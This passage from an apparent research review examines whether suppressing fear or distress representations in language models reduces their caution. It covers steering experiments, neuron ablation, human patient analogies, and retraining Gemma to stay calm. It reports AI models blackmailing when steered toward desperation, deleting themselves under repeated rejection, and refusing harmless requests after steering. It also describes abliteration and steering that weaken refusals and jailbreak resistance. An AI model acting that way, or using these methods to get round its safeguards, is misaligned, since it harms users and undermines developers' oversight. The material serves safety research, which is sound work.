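Zhou took the fear vector from photographs of everyday scenes that viewers had labelled by emotion. Frightening photographs often show disasters, so a vector made from them might partly represent rubble rather than fear. Zhou therefore screened out pictures of earthquakes, damaged buildings, fires, floods and war, which removed 45% of the fear photographs but only 7% of the happy ones. The vector is the average activation for the remaining frightening photographs minus the average for neutral ones, at three of the model's 28 layers. Zhou settled on this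 vector before testing the model on any buildings, then added half of it to the model's activations or subtracted half from them.

| Intervention | Unsafe buildings flagged (of 37) | Other buildings flagged (of 28) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear vector added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear vector subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random vector added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
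| 256 fear neurons switched off | 11 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Random neurons in the same layers | 9 | 0 | 1.44 | 1.39 |

### Less caution, but perhaps the same judgment

Adding fear lowered the criterion by 1.515 and d', the measure of discrimination, by 0.493. Subtracting fear raised the criterion by 0.814 and lowered d' by 1.628. Taken at face value, subtracting fear reduced both caution and judgment, and Zhou describes the fall in discrimination as substantial.

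The d' figure for subtraction can't support that, because it is simply the value the formula gives when a model flags nothing. The correction for zero counts turns 0 of 37 into 0.5/38 and 0 of 28 into 0.5/29, so

d' = z(1.3%) − z(1.7%) = −2.22 + 2.11 = −0.11

Any model that flags no buildings in this test gets the same score, however well it can tell them apart. When the prompt contained no worked examples, Zhou's unsteered model also flagged none and got this score.

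A model with intact judgment could easily have produced this result. If d' had stayed at 1.52 and c had risen to 3, the model would have flagged about 1.3% of unsafe buildings and had about a 63% chance of missing all 37. Zhou's method calculates a probability for each building's "unsafe" rating, so this can be checked. If unsafe buildings still had higher probabilities than the others after the subtraction, the model would have lost only caution, and a lower threshold would restore it.

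The smaller fall in d' after adding fear is also weak evidence of damage. Zhou lowered the unsteered model's threshold until it flagged 38 buildings, the same number as with fear added. This reduced d' from 1.52 to 0.53 without changing anything inside the model. Either the model's evidence doesn't follow the bell curves of equal width that the formula assumes, or the original estimate was too high because it rested on zero false alarms. With fear added, d' was 1.03 at the same number of flags. Zhou presents this as an advantage of steering over changing the threshold, but the difference is 28 unsafe buildings caught instead of 25.

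The written reports show further signs of disturbance. Steering only the report-writing stage produced 94% of the effect of adding fear, while steering only the rating stage led the model to catch one more unsafe building. The vector therefore mainly affects how the model describes the photographs, but it does more than make the damage sound better or worse. The average severity score in the reports rose from 5.0 to 6.6 when Zhou added fear, and from 5.3 to 6.6 when Zhou subtracted it, even though the model then stopped flagging buildings. Agreement on the type of construction, which has no obvious connection to fear, fell to 27 of the 65 buildings.

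These changes are still far from a breakdown. About half the reports followed the required format before steering (51%), and the share stayed much the same with fear added (46%) or subtracted (54%). GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, did break down in an informal test. Subtracting a fear direction immediately made its text incoherent, and adding more than a little made it repeat one short phrase. Those results can't show whether GPT-2 needs fear for anything, because a model that can't write a sentence can't show caution or judgment either.

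### Why switching off fear neurons did so little

Each layer of the model has 18,944 neurons of the kind Zhou studied. Zhou chose 256 that responded selectively to frightening photographs and set their values to zero. The model's recognition of frightening photographs fell by 12.9 percentage points, while its recognition of the other emotions changed by half a point on average. Zhou also switched off 80 control sets of neurons, and none had as large an effect. Some sets matched the fear neurons in number, in layer or in how active they were. Others came from rerunning the selection procedure with the emotion labels shuffled, to check that it doesn't find "fear neurons" in meaningless data.

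The neurons clearly matter for recognising fear in photographs. On the buildings, however, switching them off produced only two more flags, one of them wrong, and doubling their activity produced the same number. Only one of them was also among the 256 neurons most closely associated with an unsafe rating, which is about the overlap expected by chance.

The fear vector is a much larger target. It draws on small contributions from across a whole layer, and only 51 of the 256 neurons are in the three layers where Zhou applied it. Suppose a photograph has a reading of 10 along the vector, and the chosen neurons supply 2 of that:

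- Switching off the neurons leaves a reading of 8.
- Ablating the vector leaves 0.
- Subtracting a fixed 15 leaves −5.

People may describe all three methods as removing fear, or call both of the first two "ablation". Zhou switched off the neurons, which left most of the fear signal available, and subtracted the vector, which may have created an opposite signal. The experiment shows that pushing this model away from fear can stop it flagging unsafe buildings. It doesn't show that the model's caution normally depends on fear. Showing that would require ablating the vector itself.

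How far the subtraction overshot depends on where the building photographs started on the scale from neutral to frightening. Half the vector is half the distance between a typical neutral photograph and a typical frightening one. Subtracting it would move a typical frightening photograph only halfway to neutral, but would push a typical neutral one past neutral.

Setting a neuron to zero can overshoot as well. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models that judge whether statements are true, and measured each intervention on a neuron as a dose:

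dose = (new value − midpoint) / (normal value − midpoint)

If a neuron's value is 6 for a true statement and 2 for a matching false one, the midpoint between them is 4. For the true statement, leaving the neuron alone is a dose of 1, and setting it to 4 is a dose of 0, which removes the signal. Setting it to zero is a dose of (0 − 4)/(6 − 4) = −2, which is twice as far below the midpoint as the false statement's value. Zeroing a fear neuron with the same values for frightening and neutral scenes would overshoot in the same way. Setting it to the midpoint or its usual neutral value would better test what the model does without the signal.

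### When other parts compensate

Even a clean ablation can mislead if other parts of the network make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that after researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2. In a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives someone a drink, the model should predict "Mary". Three attention heads, components that carry information between words, help supply the name. Removing them changes the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

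Gong and colleagues treat the eight heads as dormant backups that become important once the main ones are gone. Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent backups are counterweights, which already oppose the main signal in the intact model and oppose it less as it weakens. In their account, a component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

contribution = a + g × dose

For example, with a = 1 and g = −3, the component contributes −2 when the main signal is normal and +1 when the signal is gone. It appears to compensate for the loss, although it follows the same rule in both cases. Of the 81 components tested, 68 responded to the dose in this way, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights.

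If a model stayed cautious without its fear vector because something else compensated, subtracting different amounts of the vector would help to show how. A mechanism that continually offsets changes in fear would respond even to a small reduction, while a dormant backup may not. Compensation matters to developers because a model that has lost its main danger signal may look unharmed until a later change removes the backup. Compensation could also explain why switching off Zhou's fear neurons did so little, but those neurons didn't overlap with the ones for unsafe ratings, so it is more likely that the model hardly used them for the building task.

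### What the controls rule out

Zhou's random vector had the same length as the fear vector but raised the number of unsafe buildings flagged only from 10 to 12, so the fear vector's length doesn't explain the increase to 28. The random vector also lowered d' by 0.599, slightly more than adding fear did, so there is no evidence that fear itself caused the fall in d'.

The control for subtracting fear is weaker. Zhou tested only one random vector at this strength, and only added it. Subtracting it would have been equivalent to adding another random vector, so the bigger problem is the sample of one. Five other random vectors, at twice the strength, raised the share of unsafe buildings flagged by 3.8 percentage points on average and 10.8 at most, compared with 62.2 for the fear vector. That is good evidence that the increase depends on the vector's direction. Interpreting the fall to zero would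 require knowing how often a random vector eliminates all ten of the original flags, and a few vectors are too few to show that.

Random vectors are also a fairly weak baseline, because they may have little effect on later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as politeness and found that the output hardly changed. Many different vectors can therefore have the same effect on behaviour, so a behavioural effect can't prove that a vector represents the concept it is named after.

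*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore matched vectors by how much they changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated text, instead of by length. A vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with users who are wrong changed the model's score by 4.23. The table shows the size of the effects of three kinds of control vector.

| Control vector | 95% of effects were below |
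|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 |
| Random, within the eight directions where activations vary most | 3.84 |
| Built from the same examples, with labels randomly swapped | 4.12 |

The real vector easily beat the ordinary random ones, but it narrowly failed the test against vectors with swapped labels, because four of those 320 had larger effects. All four pointed in much the same direction as the real vector (cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93), so their larger effects don't show that its direction was unimportant. The differing results show how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of control, and Zhou's fear vector has been tested against only the easiest of the three.

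Adding vectors for other emotions tests whether the effect is specific to fear. When Zhou added happiness at the same strength, the model caught just one more unsafe building, so not every emotion produces the effect. Sadness would have been a more informative comparison because it is unpleasant, like fear. But Zhou rejected every sadness setting as broken, because the model labelled at least 98.6% of the emotion photographs as sad. The effect could therefore come from unpleasantness in general. It is unlikely to come from high arousal alone, because viewers had rated the fear photographs as slightly less intense than the sad ones (3.41 against 3.75 on a scale from 0 to 6).

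Evidence from other models suggests that emotion vectors can be fairly specific. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) took emotion vectors from images and found that adding one made the model much more likely to name that emotion and less likely, on average, to name the others. Random vectors of the same length had little effect. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that steering language models towards fear made them more risk-averse when choosing between a certain gain and a lottery. This supports a link between fear and caution, but only when fear is added.

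If a vector represents something relevant, adding and subtracting it should have opposite effects. When both change a result in the same direction, it is more likely that they disturbed the model. Zhou's flags changed in opposite directions, but the severity scores in the reports rose both times. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similar mix in four models. A vector for sycophancy raised flattery when added and lowered it when subtracted, while a vector for hallucination, or making things up, slightly increased hallucination either way.

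Adding fear at least had a consistent effect across buildings. It changed 40 of the 65 ratings, making 38 of those more severe. Such consistency is unusual for steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that effects vary widely between prompts and are often the opposite of what was intended. Still, Zhou's results come from one model and only 65 buildings.

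### Entangled vectors and real damage

A vector can pass all these checks and still change behaviour for reasons unrelated to fear, because models store many concepts in overlapping directions. If the fear vector also encodes a tendency to write detailed reports, for example, subtracting it would make the reports less detailed, and the model might flag fewer buildings because it had recorded less evidence. A comparison with random vectors would not reveal this, since they contain little of either concept.

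Such entanglement is common. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours in three models while steering one behaviour at a time. Each steered behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others. The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. Most of the variation followed a single pattern, from terse answers to longer, more explanatory ones. A researcher who subtracts fear should therefore check whether the model has also begun to write less.

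Comparing vectors is a poor way to predict these side effects. The similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in the effects that Ong and colleagues measured, partly because two traits can affect each other differently. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Subtracting fear could therefore affect refusal even if the vectors for the two had low similarity.

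Steering a model for an unrelated purpose can change its safety behaviour. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering altered how well models resisted attempts to get around their safeguards and made them refuse more harmless requests. Removing the part of the vector that lay along the refusal direction only partly solved the problem. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) had more success by searching directly for the harmful part of a vector. Removing that part preserved safety and kept the intended effect. A similar search might separate a part of the fear vector that produces distressed language from a part that carries information about danger, if the two can be separated.

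Steering can also have a specific effect while damaging the model. Raj tested 109 steering settings, which shifted the intended behaviour by 12.4 percentage points on average, while three kinds of control had almost no effect. Raj had chosen the settings to limit losses on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Under the middle of three limits on those losses, accuracy on maths problems, which were not part of the selection, still fell by 10.24 points on average. With only 64 problems per model, the fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Random vectors can do similar harm when they are tuned. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random vectors tuned to maths problems lowered average accuracy across 11 tasks by 9 to 13 points.

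Zhou's results may well reflect both a specific effect of subtracting fear and general damage to the model. The change in flags depends on the vector's direction, while the changes in construction type and severity look more like side effects. Asking the model about features unrelated to danger, such as the number of storeys, would help to separate the two. If subtracting fear stopped the flags but left those answers accurate, general damage would be a poor explanation for the missing flags.

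### Side effects on unrelated decisions

Changing a model's caution in one setting can affect seemingly unrelated decisions. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared two open models with versions that other developers had altered to refuse far less often. The models predicted whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall over 18 weeks, making 21,600 predictions. None of the models refused this task, so the alteration had no refusals to remove.

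Even so, the altered versions predicted a rise more often from the same information, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. Both also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own predictions. But stated confidence rose sharply in the altered Qwen and fell slightly in the altered Gemma, so the alteration did not consistently reduce doubt. No version showed any real skill at predicting the market.

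General damage doesn't explain the optimism well, because the altered Qwen followed the required format as closely as the original. But Fafuła compared the altered models only with the originals, not with models altered by a similar amount along a random direction. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the optimism came from weakening refusal in particular or would follow from many changes of that size. The same uncertainty would apply if a model became more optimistic after a developer subtracted fear.

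## How far does evidence from brains carry over to language models?

Rats and people both inherited an amygdala from a common ancestor, so silencing it in a rat can help to explain S.M. No such ancestry links a brain to a language model. What they share is text, since people with working emotions wrote most of what the model learned from. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a Stanford neuroscience group's summary of Anthropic's experiments, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a model can teach us about those in brains. Reasoning in the other direction, from patients to models, depends on an argument from analogy:

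1. Models learn to represent emotions from human text.
2. They organise these representations much as people organise emotions.
3. The representations change a model's behaviour much as the emotions change a person's.
4. People who lose fear or distress lose some of their caution.
5. So a model that loses its fear or distress vectors will probably lose some caution too.

The brain and drug evidence supports step 4, at least for some kinds of caution. The other steps are about models.

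### Learning emotion from text

A language model predicts the next words of a story better if it represents a character's fear, because frightened characters run and hide. Anthropic compares the model to an author, and the assistant Claude to a character the author is writing. It suggests that Claude may draw on the same representations of emotion that the model uses for characters in the text, and that these could help guide Claude's actions.

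But an author can write a timid character without being timid. Medicine labels and safety manuals also describe danger without expressing fear, so a model could learn from them alone that a dose is lethal. Most of what it learns about fearlessness will come from stories about brave people, and very little from accounts of patients like S.M. A model with its fear suppressed might therefore imitate a hero more than a patient, though nobody seems to have tested this.

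Patterns in text might also drive a model's behaviour without emotion playing much part. Peiris cites war games in which three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises and never chose to withdraw. Peiris argues that if the models were following the way such crises usually unfold in writing, steering them towards calm would not stop them from escalating.

### Similar maps of emotion

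Anthropic compared its emotion vectors with human ratings of the 45 emotions that appeared in both sets. The direction along which the vectors varied most correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.81, and the next correlated with rated arousal at 0.66. The first therefore accounts for 66% of the variation in pleasantness ratings, and the second for 44% of the variation in arousal ratings. But the two directions account for only 26% and 15% of the variation among the vectors themselves, which leaves 59% for other differences.

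The resemblance shows that the model learned how people relate emotions to one another. Someone born blind can similarly learn that orange is closer to red than to blue. Anthropic doesn't find the result surprising and expects a much simpler model of word meanings to produce a similar map. We can also infer little about caution from the map, because fear and anger are close together on it and may push people's decisions in opposite directions.

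### Similar effects on behaviour

Steering experiments are better evidence for the analogy. Anthropic used 35 emotion vectors to steer Claude's choices between activities, and the vectors whose readings had best predicted its preferences also tended to shift them most (r = 0.85). Steering toward desperation increased blackmail, as we might expect desperation to do in a person.

Other results fit less well. For example, joy made Llama refuse more harmful requests. Peiris reports that in Anthropic's later tests, emotion readings on the tasks that models preferred correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, but with valence (pleasantness) at only −0.14 to 0.22. People usually prefer what they find pleasant. Anthropic took these readings as a sign of engagement more than of positive feeling.

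Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that emotion vectors affect what a model does but calls this a weak form of use. Steering experiments have not shown the coordinated changes in attention, memory and readiness to act that fear produces in a person. If a fear vector does only part of what fear does in a person, removing it should have only some of the effects of losing fear.

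### What a model lacks

A frightened person usually stays frightened for a while, but Claude's emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. Anthropic wrote messages in which the user's emotion should differ from Claude's, such as a cheerful plan to drive all night without sleep. The vectors' activations at the end of the message barely correlated with those just before the reply (r = 0.11). The model can still use emotional context from earlier text. After a user described a marriage as going badly or going well, the model's later layers preserved the difference while it processed an identical sentence about an anniversary party.

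Ablating fear throughout a conversation would therefore affect the model's own replies and how it represents frightened users and fictional characters. S.M., who often fails to recognise fear in faces, is a closer parallel than someone who has taken a tranquilliser. A model that no longer detects a user's fear could miss an emergency even if it is otherwise as cautious as before.

A model also has no body. Zare argues that pleasant and unpleasant states matter to an animal because it has a body to regulate, whereas deleting the wrong files does a model no harm. The findings on propranolol and carbon dioxide are hard to apply to models because both act through the body. The lack of a body matters less for Damasio's "as if" loop, which requires no change in the body. A model could in principle do something similar with what it has learned about bodies from text.

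The small overlap between Claude's unsafe-code feature and its emotion vectors suggests that models may represent danger separately from fear. This does not clearly distinguish them from people, since S.M. also knew that snakes were dangerous. The analogy fails only if knowledge of danger controls a model's actions better than it controlled hers. The evidence for this is mixed, because the unsafe-code feature led Claude to refuse only when researchers strongly amplified it.

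Finally, the card players had to learn from their losses, whereas a deployed model has already done most of its learning, and its weights don't change when something goes wrong. If a developer ablates fear at that point, the rest of the network keeps whatever caution it learned in training. The human evidence is more relevant to agents in long sessions, which can adjust to mistakes still visible in their context, and to models whose fear is removed before safety training is complete.

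### Knowing about harm without feeling it

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can't feel pain, though they can usually feel touch. They often die in childhood because they fail to notice injuries and illnesses, according to *Congenital insensitivity to pain* (Nagasako, Oaklander and Dworkin, 2003). Low intelligence doesn't explain this. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010) describes three sisters of normal intelligence, aged 15, 5 and 3, with a history of burns, broken bones and lost toes. All three had bitten off the tips of their tongues. The family learned of one girl's broken shin only because she was limping.

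Explicit knowledge did help a British girl in the same paper. As a baby she injured her fingers by biting them, but by the age of five she had stopped after adults taught her and reasoned with her. Such knowledge could not help with an injury nobody could see, such as the bone she broke in her foot at four. Doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, and weeks passed before anyone X-rayed the foot.

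Other people can supply some of the warnings that patients with congenital insensitivity to pain don't get from their own bodies. Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, write that careful medical attention can lengthen these patients' lives. Rangith (2026), in *When Pain Cannot Protect*, describes a young woman with the condition who repeatedly harmed herself, and calls for safeguards on psychiatric wards that don't rely on pain. However, these patients lack both the signal that they are injured and the unpleasantness of pain. They are more like an agent that gets no report that its command destroyed something than like a model without a fear vector.

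A woman in Scotland seems to feel little anxiety or pain. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide*, traced this to two genetic changes, a common variant of the gene FAAH and a missing stretch of DNA in its neighbour, FAAH-OUT. Together they appear to slow the breakdown of anandamide, a cannabis-like substance the body makes, and her blood contained 70% more of it than other people's. At 66 she needed only paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She scored 0 out of 21 on an anxiety questionnaire and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

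She presumably knew that hot things burn, yet she had burned herself many times and often noticed only when she smelled her burning flesh. We can't blame her lack of anxiety for this, because she was also less sensitive to painful heat and had long-standing memory lapses. The Conversation's *The painless woman helps us see how anxiety and fear fit in* says that she perceives some pain normally and that she has lived this long partly by luck. Researchers would never have heard of a similar person who died young. Still, she had reached her late sixties in good health, apart from arthritis, and nothing in the case report suggests that she sought out danger as S.M. did. Very low anxiety evidently doesn't have to ruin a life, although nobody reported testing how she makes risky choices.

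Explicit knowledge seems to help least in pain asymbolia, in which people feel pain but don't mind it. *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) describes six patients with damage on one side of the brain that included the insula, a region that processes signals from the body. The patients did not pull away from painful stimuli or flinch at threatening gestures, and five ignored spoken threats. They seemed unconcerned and unable to learn to protect themselves.

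*Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (Klein and Duval, 2023) sets out two explanations of pain asymbolia. The philosopher Nikola Grahek held that the patients' pain has lost its unpleasantness and its power to motivate. Klein thinks the pain is unchanged, but the patients no longer care about their bodies. He notes reports of patients who were indifferent to loud noises and oncoming trucks. The indifference to trucks favours his explanation, because an oncoming truck is dangerous but hasn't yet caused any pain.

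The evidence for asymbolia is thin, however. According to *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Berthier and colleagues tested patients soon after their strokes, the damage often extended beyond the insula, and no one had since replicated the finding. The patient the paper describes had damage to the insula, amygdala and anterior cingulate, another region linked to the unpleasantness of pain, but still responded emotionally to pain.

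Avoidance can also persist without distress. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) describes people who had lobotomies for chronic pain. They said the pain felt as intense as before but no longer troubled them. Their automatic reactions to painful stimuli were still intact or even exaggerated. Nagasako and colleagues mention a man with the reverse of asymbolia. He couldn't say what was touching his left hand, or where, but he found it clearly unpleasant and wanted to avoid it.

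### Emotion as information and emotion as valuing

One view is that emotions provide information. Fear is a sign that something is probably dangerous, and a person could learn the same thing from a label, a smell or a parent's warning. The other view is that emotions are themselves how people value things. Fear is part of what makes danger matter to a person, so someone without it could know every relevant fact and still not be moved to act.

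A simple rule shows how these differ. Suppose an agent holds back from an action when

p × M > B

where p is its estimate of the chance of harm, M is the weight it gives that harm, and B is the benefit of going ahead. A command to free up disk space has a 2% chance of destroying someone's work, with M = 100 and B = 1. Since 0.02 × 100 = 2, the agent stops.

If fear supplied the information, losing it might lower the agent's estimate to 0.5%. The result is then 0.5, so the agent runs the command, but a warning that restores the estimate to 2% would stop it. If fear supplied the weight, losing it might lower M to 20. The result is then 0.4, and even a warning that doubles the risk to 4% raises the result only to 0.8, so the agent still runs the command.

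The girl who stopped biting her fingers fits the information view, but the sight of blood upset her, so she still disliked some signs of injury. The valuing view is a better fit for S.M., the patients with asymbolia, and the card players who kept choosing decks they knew were bad. These cases suggest that knowledge can replace a missing signal when someone still cares about the outcome, but helps much less when they don't.

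For a model with its fear vector ablated, the two views make different predictions:

| | Information, available elsewhere in the model | Information, not available elsewhere | Valuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "is this dangerous?" | Accurate | Less accurate | Accurate |
| Response to an unmarked danger | Holds back | Often goes ahead | Often goes ahead |
| Response after an explicit warning | Holds back | Holds back | Often still goes ahead |
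| Discrimination (d') in its actions | Unchanged | Lower | Unchanged |
| Criterion (c) in its actions | Unchanged | May rise | Higher |

Experimenters could tell these apart by asking the model about a danger, watching what it does, and then repeating the test with a warning. A safety quiz alone would not detect a loss of valuing, just as asking S.M. about snakes would not have revealed her problem.

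Both views may well be partly right. The "terrified" reading that rose with the Tylenol dose looks like information, while the shifts in Claude's preferences under steering look more like valuing, although steering might also have changed how Claude understood the activities. Neither view implies that suppressing these emotions would remove all of a model's caution. Training can reward refusals directly, and that habit need not depend on fear, much as the lobotomy patients' reflexes did not depend on distress. Familiar harmful requests would then be a poor test of whether caution had weakened, because the model could refuse them out of habit and still be careless with a danger that was absent from its training.

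### Which human evidence transfers best

Findings that don't depend on how brains produce emotion carry over most safely to language models. The coin-toss experiment showed that bolder players earn more when the bets are good, which is true of any decision-maker. Cases that separate knowing from acting are also a good guide to what experimenters should measure, even if models turn out not to separate the two.

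Studies of how fear and anger affect healthy people's choices are a reasonable basis for predictions about language models, because people write about such choices and models learn from that writing. These studies are less useful for estimating the size of an effect, which varies widely even among people. Experiments that rely on heart rate, breathing or learning from repeated losses carry over least well to a deployed model.

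Rats whose amygdala was silenced with a drug are a better comparison than S.M. for a model whose fear vector is removed after training, because neither the rats nor the model has time to adapt to the loss. S.M. is more like a model that goes through much of its training without fear.

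## Can distress be reduced without losing caution?

Researchers have trained most of the visible distress out of one model, Google's open Gemma-3-27B. Their experiments are the closest test so far of what a developer might do to a product. The researchers measured distress carefully but barely measured caution, and published versions of their main result on refusals have opposite meanings.

### How rejection produces distress

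In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders gave nine models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles, then told them two to seven times that their answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each reply from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (breakdown), and 5 or more counted as high frustration. Across all tests, 35% of Gemma 27B's replies reached that level, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. In the longest conversations, Gemma 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

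Gemma's frustration scores stayed flat when the user replied "Okay" or "Continue" instead of rejecting its answers, although the puzzles were just as impossible, so failure alone didn't cause the distress. Seeing its own earlier replies made the distress worse. When those replies were hidden, about 14% of its puzzle answers showed high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% normally.

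Distress that depends so much on the user's verdict is a poor guide to whether anything is wrong. After users rejected its answers about who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, Gemma agreed with them and said it was "incredibly frustrated" with itself. When users kept asking about a "De Monsa rule", the smaller Gemma-3-12B apologised profusely and described a provision of US copyright law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept saying it didn't know of such a rule and wouldn't invent one. These are only examples, but in both, Gemma's distress accompanied worse judgment.

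### What 280 training pairs changed

Soligo and colleagues then retrained Gemma with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same conversation, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. The preferred replies were calm ones that Gemma had written when given reassuring prompts, and the rejected ones had scored 3 or more for frustration. After one pass through 280 pairs, all about number puzzles, the share of high-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. It also fell on ordinary questions, which weren't in the training data. Training on calm replies alone didn't work.

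The retrained Gemma model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning, common misconceptions and emotional understanding. It also expressed less negative emotion than the original when another AI model tried to provoke anger, fear, depression and frustration in open-ended conversations. None of these tests measured whether it avoided risks or refused harmful requests.

Two further checks suggest that the training changed more than Gemma's final choice of words. Training only layers 40 and above, out of 62, had little effect, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training them all. The researchers also measured how strongly activations in the middle layers favoured about 1,200 emotion words. On the same frustrated conversations, the readings for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model and 0.5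 in the retrained one. But training that makes emotion words less likely could lower this measure without removing the state's other effects. It would be useful to also measure activations along emotion vectors built from stories.

The training also didn't teach Gemma to recover from frustration. When the researchers had the retrained model continue an extremely frustrated reply from partway through, 38% of its continuations still showed high frustration. After the training, Gemma seems less likely to start spiraling but still capable of it.

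The choice of pairs may have discouraged Gemma from honestly admitting failure. Two-thirds of the rejected replies scored exactly 3, and only about 12% scored 5 or more, so the training mostly discouraged moderate frustration. Replies in that range include remarks such as "I give up and cannot find the right arrangement", which is a reasonable response to an impossible puzzle. But some of the preferred replies offered to prove that a puzzle was impossible, so the training may not have discouraged honesty. Comparing how often Gemma admitted failure before and after training would show whether it did.

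### A refusal result with two meanings

Shah (2026), in *Gemma Gets Help*, extended the rejections to 20 turns and gave Gemma a command it could use to delete itself. Gemma used it in 49% of conversations about maths puzzles and 36% of those about ordinary requests, but almost never when the user accepted its answers. Encouraging rejections, such as "Great effort! You're getting closer!", cut self-deletion on the puzzles roughly fourfold. But among conversations that reached turn 20, Gemma showed more frustration on average with encouraging rejections than with neutral ones. Shah suggests that encouragement lets pressure build up. A simpler explanation is that fewer of the most frustrated conversations ended early with encouragement, so more of them were included in the average.

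Rewriting Gemma's earlier replies to sound calm didn't help for long either, and high frustration returned within five to seven turns. Retraining worked much better. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used consistency training, which teaches a model to respond in the same way whether or not a prompt contains something that would normally change its response. It trained Gemma to reply calmly at 1,868 points where rejection had produced a frustrated reply. The calm reply was usually one Gemma had written when asked the same question without any rejections. At turn 20, the share of high-frustration replies fell from 89% to zero on puzzles and from 62% to zero on ordinary requests.

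They compared this version with one trained on ordinary instructions and three trained to match internal activations instead of words. The table also shows results on ClearHarm, a set of 179 harmful requests, and on a test of whether the model shifts towards the views of people such as Hitler when biographical facts about them are placed after a question.

| Training | Average frustration on puzzles (0–10) | ClearHarm result | Alignment with facts about harmful people (0–100, higher is better) |
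|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 49% | 77.8 |
| Ordinary instructions | 3.20 | 65% | 67.8 |
| Calm replies | 0.54 | 87% | 48.0 |
| Matching activations (three methods) | 5.31–6.11 | 34–39% | 76.4–80.8 |

In their main text, Gautam and colleagues treat the ClearHarm result as the share of harmful requests that succeeded. They suggest it rose to 87% because Gemma learned to stay calm and keep engaging when it should have refused. In their appendix, they treat the same figures as the share of requests that Gemma refused, as does Shah. If the main text is right, this is some of the strongest evidence that reducing distress makes a model less cautious, but if the appendix is right, the calmest version was also the most cautious.

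The second reading seems more likely. The appendix gives the sample size and results for all the versions, and the paper's introduction says that matching activations reduced refusal. But someone should rerun the requests before a developer relies on either reading. Even on the favourable reading, ordinary instruction training produced 16 of the 38 extra percentage points. All the requests were also harmful, so the test can't distinguish better judgment from a greater readiness to refuse anything.

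Other results suggest that training on calm replies has a downside. The trained version's alignment score fell by about 30 points when facts about harmful people came after the question, though it rose by about ten when they came first. Shah reports no significant change when the facts came after, so this finding needs repeating too. In both accounts, misleading arguments swayed the trained version more often, by 14.4 percentage points on one test. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it had learned to engage politely with such arguments when it should have pushed back.

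The training method could explain this, because the calm replies mostly came from conversations in which nobody had objected. Gemma may have learned to disregard objections as well as to stay calm. Disregarding objections helps when the user is wrong. In one conversation, the retrained model kept giving the correct answer to a puzzle after the user had rejected it 13 times, by which point the original model had deleted itself. But the experiments did not test whether the calm model would still correct a real mistake. A coding agent, for example, needs to notice when its tests keep failing, even if it stays calm.

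### Distress in words and distress elsewhere

Training can reduce distressed language without removing the other effects of a hostile message. *gemma-2-9b-it DGS Phase-4 DPO adapter*, published by ebt005 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes an experiment on this question. The experiment used a smaller and older model, Gemma 2 9B, and did not test caution.

ebt005 tested whether training a model to use less distressed language would also change less visible signs of difficulty, such as a smaller margin between its preferred answer and the alternatives, or less consistent answers when it tried again. The model answered multiple-choice science questions, and when it was right, a hostile message falsely told it that it was wrong. ebt005 then trained one version to prefer less distressed replies and a placebo version to prefer shorter ones.

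The first version used 65.8% less distressed language on new questions, short of the 80% that the preregistered plan required for a clean test. The placebo version used 34.2% less, so about half the reduction could have come from preferring shorter replies. The difference in answer margin between hostile and neutral messages was as large as before training. This suggests that the hostile message still affected the model after its language became calmer, but the evidence is weak, partly because much of the distressed language remained and partly because the original replies had averaged only 1.4 out of 10 for distress.

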